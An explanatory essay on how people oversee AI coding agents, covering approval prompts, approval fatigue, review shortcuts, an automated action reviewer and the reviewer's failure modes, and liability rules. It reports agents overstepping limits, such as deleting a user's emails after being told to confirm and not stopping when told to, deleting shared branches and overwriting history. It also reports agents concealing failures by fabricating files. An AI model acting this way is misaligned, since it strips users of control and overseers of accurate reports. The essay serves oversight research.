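Users can redirect an agent only if they notice that something is going wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. The interviews date from summer 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so people elsewhere may divide their effort differently.

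### Before the agent starts

Developers set limits in an agent's settings and in a file of standing instructions. One developer keeps a list of things the agent may never delete, and others forbid certain code libraries. A limit that the software enforces keeps working when the user is tired or absent. But someone has to foresee the failure, and a limit doesn't ensure that permitted work is done well. A ban on uploads would have protected the transport authority's passenger counts, but the agent could still have mistaken the effect of new counters for a rise in passengers.

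Plain-language instructions are weaker because the agent may not follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, while the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things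 and reading private data.

People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the extra ones, while people who had written rules blocked only 40%. Lax rules explain little of the gap, since only 15 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. People had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 67% of the extra actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps people who have written rules feel already protected by them, but the experiment can't show this. Some of the extra actions were also fairly harmless. For example, 88% of the people without rules let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

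Planning with an agent helps people catch misunderstandings before they cause problems. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, and split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately. When the agent still didn't understand, one developer would write the crucial lines of code and let it do the rest. Another learned not to leave decisions to the agent after it made a technical choice in one part of a project, forgot it hours later, and made a different choice in another.

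The hard part is knowing how much to tell the agent. Developers had to explain things that any colleague would assume, such as which programming language to use, and still couldn't tell whether they had covered everything the agent needed. A plan also can't account for problems that nobody foresaw, and the agent may not follow it even after a person approves it.

### While the agent works

Live monitoring is the only way for a person to catch a mistake that arises after the plan is made and does its damage before the run ends. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely did it. Most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something seemed wrong, and they relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that closer watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small. When developers did find a mistake partway through,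 they often failed to correct the agent, and one developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Other studies found that people watched agents more. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

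*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 12 daily agent users often watched their agents for mistakes. One saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the trace, the running record of an agent's steps and stated reasons, impossible to follow. One participant often failed to notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it. A trace can also mislead. One of the developers in the 2025 interviews estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was always confident but wrong 10% of the time.

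Many runs last a few minutes, so users either sit and watch or start something else and lose track. Pu and colleagues built a side panel for these waits. It lists choices the agent made without instructions and answers questions without interrupting the run. In a test with 16 people, users switched away less, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own requests. Their mental workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

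In usage data from Claude Code, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting.

Users don't interrupt agents only to correct them. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The figures therefore show that experienced users remain active, but not how many mistakes they catch. People who keep using the product may also have differed from other users from the start.

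Oversight also seems to decrease as work gets more complex. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for complex goals. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

### After the agent finishes

Reviewing an agent's work afterward was the kind of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about most. It can catch any error that shows in the result, including ones nobody anticipated, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. Developers reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read every line of code that colleagues' systems would rely on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

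Reviewing is slow because the developer didn't write the code. One spent a long time finding out how to change something as small as a font size. Every correction also creates more to review, since an agent that fixes one thing may alter others. Developers therefore took four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, although agents can depart from their plans.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
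- They skimmed the results and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, which is where they were least able to notice a mistake.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed. Shi and colleagues found that different AI models tend to fail on the same questions, so agreement between agents is a weaker check than it seems.

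Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people review an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right figure.

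The researchers then prepared three kinds of summary by hand. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly. Each design was tested on different tasks, so these figures are only loosely comparable. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable overall and still contain a mistake in one step.

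For the last study, the researchers added the checklist and links to the evidence to an ordinary trace. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two judgments out of 48. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6. With so few people these figures are rough, but they suggest that a clearer display can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate.

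### How people answer approval prompts

An agent that asks for approval stops until the user answers, so the user doesn't have to keep watching it. But the answer can be worthless if the user pays less attention after answering many prompts (approval fatigue) or tends to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong (automation bias).

Permission prompts often give people little to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a file named setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The paper examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent had blanket permission to act,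 and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

Better approval prompts help, though they take longer to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file named report.csv. The request doesn't reveal that the agent filled the file with raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

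| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

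Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging it around the consequence also helped, because after statistical adjustment the results are compatible with no difference from the log. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Each decision also took twice as long, so a user who sees 100 prompts a day would spend roughly 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

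Many people don't read agents' permission prompts carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 agent users said they did, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

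Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Code review doesn't make up for approving actions this way, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

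Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the remaining prompts. These findings are all self-reported, and people may not remember how carefully they read.

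### Testers against an automated reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. In the new default, auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version worked:

1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
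2. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it objects, the reviewer reasons through the same case more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

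For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). If the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this reviewer with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no harmful effect. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

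| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a human tester and the reviewer had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone, because the testers missed almost everything the reviewer missed.

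The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't establish that they read plans more carefully. Still, the rejections show that many users form an opinion about a plan and act on it.

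The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the results to explain why it was changing the default. The testers worked in an artificial setting with none of their own files at risk. They also did only one kind of review, approving single commands, so the result doesn't show how well people judge plans, watch a run or check finished work.

Other experiments found people much more alert. Yan's participants blocked 60% of the extra actions when they decided on each one, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the most basic prompt. The studies differed in their participants and dangers, but also in how often bad requests appeared. Half of the requests were unsafe in Hossain and colleagues' study, and seven of 18 went too far in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Someone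 who keeps meeting bad requests has a reason to read them all. Bad requests are rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's test is more realistic in this respect, though its testers had less to lose.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It counted those in which the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. This happened in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

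The automated reviewer makes mistakes too. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer may be worse than manual review for anyone who carefully checks every action.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that human oversight gets worse the longer people rely on agents. In their 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, Mitchell and Ghosh preferred systems that leave people some control, and the new argument raises a problem for those systems too.

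They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, yet still has to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents in four steps:

1. An agent does the work through which its user would have gained, or kept, the skill to judge it.
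2. Because the agent seldom needs help, the user stops following closely and can't easily step back in.
3. An overloaded user relies on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent.
4. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success, training favours agents whose work is easy to approve. Confident summaries and simplified plans then make careful review even rarer.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

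The evidence that overseers lose attention is fairly strong. Developers skim and take shortcuts, and Anthropic's testers did worse as they saw more prompts. But the testers' decline happened within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit. A rest might reverse it, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover.

The evidence that people lose skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions, but that doesn't establish that they became worse at writing. The colonoscopy study described earlier is more relevant because it measured what doctors found without AI after a period of working with it, but its results are disputed. Neither study followed people who oversee agents. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which doesn't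 fit the simple idea that people gradually become less involved.

The last step is a warning about what could happen. Salerno and colleagues' finding supports part of the warning, because if people approve actions out of fatigue, their approvals are poor training data. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't claim to have observed all of it in any agent.

Their slogan is also slightly misleading about the cause. People lose a skill because they stop doing the work, and they would stop doing it under full autonomy too. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer autonomous agents, but it does count against assuming that a system is safe because a person is present. It also complicates the plan to develop collaboration first and autonomy later, because the people who are supposed to judge whether agents are ready for more autonomy may become worse judges in the meantime.

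Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that agents' effects on people are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for users to evaluate, whereas users have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is still under way. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. These differences will make adapting harder, but people could still do it. Claude Code users have already adapted by approving less and interrupting more. But the developers Wu and colleagues studied didn't approve actions more carefully when they knew about past problems, so experience doesn't reliably make people more cautious.

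Experiments give mixed support to another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants became more confident in their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection, but point out that people need skill and attention to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

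The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliable alignment, and that even a very good agent will sometimes fail because its users want conflicting things. Agents aligned by training on people's ratings will also learn tired raters' mistakes. These are good replies to the claim that agents need no oversight, but they are less effective against the claim that another AI system could do much of the overseeing, which Anthropic's comparison makes harder to dismiss.

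### Remedies for tired and unpractised reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design for the people who oversee agents, and employers to organise work around those people. They collect remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction but don't test the remedies on agents.

Some remedies make users do more before they approve an action, such as writing down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation or saying which assumption their approval rests on. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that making people consider more before approving can prevent mistakes, though their study gave people more information rather than asking them questions. The extra steps take time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. If users can switch the steps off, many probably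 will. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

In batch review, the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes at once, so the user is interrupted less often and can see how the changes fit together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without reading them, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check. But 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes spread over many files, so batches have to stay small. Batch review also doesn't suit payments, e-mails and other actions that can't wait for the end of a batch.

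An employer could plant known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them. Anthropic's changed prompt was such a test. A reviewer who approves a planted error could then take a break, switch to other work or get more training. Planted errors would also make bad requests more common, which might keep reviewers reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge staff, and that people may learn to pass the tests instead of reviewing well.

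Rotating reviewers and giving them breaks addresses fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the benefit is limited. Its testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If real users are similar, a company whose reviewers were always fresh would still miss about five in six.

Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill. A programmer might write some features alone, and the transport analyst might fit a trend by hand a few times a year. This takes some of the time the agent saves, so a company under pressure is likely to drop it first. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also ask employers to stop rewarding sheer output and to have an agent's work checked by people who don't benefit when it passes.

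### Does automated review rescue collaboration or replace it?

Automated review mostly replaces people for approving single actions, and the evidence suggests that little is lost. In Anthropic's experiment, a person working alongside the automated reviewer would have stopped six more dangerous commands out of 1,053, but would have had to answer every prompt. Referring only the difficult cases to a person may not help much either. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model sorted the 18 actions and referred all seven of the extra ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. People who mainly click "allow" therefore add little protection to a human-agent system, which weakens Zou and colleagues' premise that human participation repairs an agent's faults, at least for this kind of participation.

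But the reviewer checks only whether an action is dangerous and whether it is permitted, and those checks wouldn't stop the bus report's agent from drawing a false trend. Judging the quality of the work also depends partly on what the user wants. When three of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, one wanted to use the average price, another the maximum and the third only weekend prices. An automated reviewer couldn't have told which was right without asking them.

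In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, when one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared version history. The best protection against such mistakes is for the user to make clear what the agent may do by agreeing on limits and plans before the work starts.

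Automated review could therefore help collaboration if people spend the time they save on plans, questions and results, where they contribute more. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that many would. But they could also use the time to start more agents. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and one of its customers, the self-driving company Nuro, delegates work to agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning.

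It also makes that check more important. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and 69% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who normally leaves this to the automated reviewer would then have little recent practice at it when a mistake could do the most harm.

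## Who is responsible when a person supervises an agent

When a supervised agent does harm, the supervisor is the obvious person to hold responsible. Zou and colleagues see this as an advantage of human-agent systems. They write that if a person takes part in the decisions, the operator or supervisor "can often be designated the responsible party", which is legally simpler than when an agent makes a serious mistake by itself.

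This is true if accountability only requires naming someone responsible, but a company can do that for an autonomous agent too. For example, an insurer whose agent settles claims unattended can make the head of the claims department answer for every decision. The premise favours human-agent systems only if the person in the loop could have prevented the harm.

The word "responsible" has several meanings. After an accident, an employee may have to explain what happened, the employer may have to pay, and the company that made the software may deserve most of the blame.

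### When it is fair to blame the supervisor

Blaming a supervisor for an agent's mistake is fair only under four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor could see, or reasonably find out, what the agent was doing and why it might be wrong.
- **Time:** the supervisor had long enough to examine it.
- **Competence:** the supervisor had the skill to recognise the mistake.
- **Power to intervene:** the supervisor could have stopped or changed the action before it did harm.

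Someone who lacks one of these has an excuse, unless the lack is their own fault. For example, a developer who switched off the approval prompts can't use never having seen the command as an excuse.

Power also depends on incentives. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that overseers must want to do the job well and be rewarded for it. An employee whose bonus depends on finishing a project on time can refuse a command, but will lose the bonus if the refusal makes the project late.

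The conditions give different results for a doctor, a developer and a manager.

| | Doctor who checks one recommendation | Developer who approves the hundredth command of the day | Manager who sees only a finished result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the patient's record and the recommendation | Often sees only a line of code | Sees none of the steps |
| Time | Several minutes | A few seconds, if the work is to keep moving | Enough to read the result |
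| Competence | Has the training to judge it | Usually understands the command | Varies |
| Power | Can choose a different treatment | Can refuse | Can reject the result but not undo the agent's actions |

Suppose a doctor checks the drug doses that a program recommends. If the program recommends ten times the normal dose and the doctor approves it, blaming the doctor is fair. But the program might instead recommend slightly too much for people with kidney disease because its developer trained it on too few such patients. If the dose looks normal, the doctor has no way to notice the problem, whereas the developer could have found it through testing. The hospital may also be responsible if it makes a doctor check 200 recommendations in a shift, because the doctor then has little chance of catching errors.

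Suppose a developer supervising an agent approves a command that deletes a customer database. The developer was competent and free to refuse, but approvals become habitual. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If 19 people in 20 would have made the same mistake, making it is weak evidence that this developer was unusually careless. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged the work so that safety depended on the hundredth approval being as careful as the first. The developer is still partly responsible, and more so if the command was plainly destructive or they set their own pace.

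The manager receives the bus report and doesn't know that the agent uploaded passengers' travel records to an outside service while writing it. Even a careful reading might not reveal such a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by replacing sources they couldn't reach or fabricating files. It would be unfair to blame the manager for failing to stop the upload, but the manager may be responsible for giving an agent both passenger data and unrestricted internet access, and for publishing its figures without having them checked. That would be equally true if the company called the agent fully autonomous and never called the manager a supervisor.

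So the accountability premise works well for the doctor and partly for the developer. It adds nothing in the manager's case.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a supervisor can also make accountability seem clearer than it is. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed when people and machines share control, using several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a person in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, whether or not anyone intended it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

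The deleted database could easily produce one. The log accurately records that the developer clicked "allow" at 4:12 p.m., but it leaves out the hundred prompts, the unreadable line of code and the deadline. The employer can truthfully tell its customers that a person approved the deletion, and the software company can point out that its product displayed a permission prompt first. An investigator who stops there has identified who approved the deletion but not the conditions that could cause another accident.

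Elish's account contradicts Zou and colleagues on whether involving a person simplifies accountability. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgment can always overrule the machine, but in practice shared control complicates accountability.

Misplaced blame also removes a reason to fix the problem. Suppose a software company could spend $200,000 on clearer approval prompts, which would prevent ten accidents a year that cost its customers $50,000 each. If the customers bear those losses and blame their own employees, the software company gains little from the improvement. If it had to pay for the accidents, the improvement would leave it $300,000 better off in the first year. But if it had to pay for everything, users would have less reason to read the prompts.

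Elish's cases establish that people with little control sometimes take the blame, but a handful of famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and these accidents came before LLM agents. Some operators who get blamed are not crumple zones, because they had real control over what happened, as the doctor who approved the tenfold dose did.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Some policies let government agencies use algorithms for important decisions as long as a person oversees them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people can't reliably prevent the harms these algorithms cause, so the policies create a "false sense of security" and reduce scrutiny of the algorithms. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid answering for the results by pointing to the employee who oversees it.

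Green accepts that human oversight might be a reasonable compromise if it worked. The argument therefore depends on how well people oversee a particular system and on what the agency using it would have done without an oversight policy. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of applications for a benefit, and an employee who reviews its decisions corrects a fifth of those errors, leaving 8%. The policy helps if the agency would otherwise have used the algorithm without review, but it makes things worse if the agency would otherwise have kept experienced staff who wrongly reject 5%, because the policy made the algorithm acceptable.

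Green wrote about government algorithms rather than LLM agents. The criticism applies best to rules that an agency could satisfy by having someone click "allow" on every request. It is weaker where tests show that reviewers catch most serious errors, as they might if they reviewed a few plans instead of hundreds of commands. An agency could run such a test before relying on human oversight.

### Giving developers and employers a share

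Defenders of the premise can reply that naming a supervisor doesn't have to excuse anyone else. Zou and colleagues write only that the supervisor can "often" be the responsible party, and they concede that liability gets more complicated when an agent's behaviour drifts over time. Their design guidelines also mention RACI charts, which managers use to specify who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. A chart that included the developer and the employer as well as the user would make the user less likely to become a crumple zone.

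A stronger reply is to improve the supervisor's position. Mitchell and colleagues want developers, deployers (the organisations that put agents to work) and users to share oversight. They argue that it now falls almost entirely on users. Companies and policymakers tell users to audit and check the output, but mostly don't give them the means to do so.

Some of their proposals would also help investigators assign responsibility. If the doctor records a dose before seeing the program's recommendation, an investigator can later tell whether the doctor made an independent judgment. An employer could also track how long reviews take. If the average falls from 40 seconds to three while reviewers keep approving the same share of requests, the employer has good reason to suspect that the reviewers have stopped reading. It then has the knowledge and the power to act, so it bears more of the responsibility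 for the next accident. Some employers might therefore prefer not to collect the data unless the law required it.

Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out. An employer controls its staff's workload, training and authority, but it is poorly placed to find an agent's hidden faults because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, thorough testing of multi-step agents costs more than most deployers can afford. Developers are better placed to do that testing and to write informative prompts. Users can then reasonably answer for mistakes they had a fair chance to notice.

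### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides some of these duties in a similar way. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The provider can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

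The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The first three items mostly concern knowledge and the last two concern power. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Article 14 doesn't mention time. A hospital could meet every item on the list and still give its doctor 200 recommendations to check. A court might decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, but the text leaves this open.

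The item on automation bias is also weak, because people can know that they tend to click through prompts and still do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also says the awareness requirement is likely to be hard to enforce.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. People must therefore check the result, whereas the general rules require only that they be able to. The law can waive the second check for police work, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

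None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were running late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The later date would probably apply to the doctor's program.

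Even then, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The article also covers only high-risk systems. Most coding agents are not high-risk, so it would usually not protect the developer with the hundred prompts.

### Who would pay

Article 14 regulates how companies design and supply AI systems but doesn't determine who compensates victims when oversight fails. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving agents. The debate includes harm that agents cause during testing, before they have customers to supervise them.

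Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives are drafting the SAFE AI Act, which they announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill is a discussion draft, and they were still asking experts for comments in November. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require AI companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

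Other proposals in Congress would divide liability differently. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act (text on congress.wiki) would create federal product liability rules for AI, partly because its sponsors think unpredictable liability endangers public safety. The RISE Act would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and their models' specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). People harmed by an AI system might then have to sue the professional or company that used it.

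The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help an outsider whose data an agent leaked, but perhaps not a customer whose own database it deleted, because a customer isn't a third party. The rule is harder to apply if the user clicked "allow" before the leak. If approval makes the action intended, developers could avoid liability by adding more prompts, and users would be legally responsible for failures they could do little to prevent. If approval never matters, developers would have to pay even for leaks that a user knowingly authorised. A fairer rule would count approval only if the user had a real chance to understand the action and stop it.

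## When more autonomy should be granted

Zou and colleagues argue that human-agent systems should come before AI autonomy. "Before" could mean three things:

- Researchers should postpone work on autonomous agents.
- Researchers can carry on with that work, but companies should postpone deploying the results.
- Both should shift effort towards collaboration and judge progress by it, without necessarily postponing anything.

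Their text gives the first reading little support. They never ask anyone to stop studying autonomy, and they deny that their proposal retreats from AI's ambitious goals. Postponing that research would also delay the decline in human involvement that they expect.

The second reading has clear but limited support. The paper warns against the "premature and widespread deployment" of fully autonomous agents, mainly in complex real-world settings. A small trial, or an unattended agent with a simple job, would hardly conflict with that warning.

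The third reading fits best, because they call for a "strategic shift from aggressively pursuing full autonomy" in their conclusion and propose a new measure of progress in their abstract. So the priority claim is mostly about where effort should go, and secondarily a warning about deployment.

Postponing deployment still requires a test for when to stop waiting, which Zou and colleagues don't provide. Shifting effort to collaboration requires a way to score it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the shift has happened. Zou and colleagues list five things to evaluate, from task results to the user's mental workload, but don't provide a finished score.

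### Earning autonomy in stages

The 2026 Singapore Consensus contains the principle that agents earn autonomy instead of getting it by default, which could serve as the basis of a test for granting more of it. The consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting and has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, with closer checks on actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. A developer can relax the approval requirements once its agent has demonstrated reliability.

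Singapore's framework for agents recommends requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has singled out. Autonomy can also be reduced after it is granted. Amazon Web Services describes systems that start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy after a security event.

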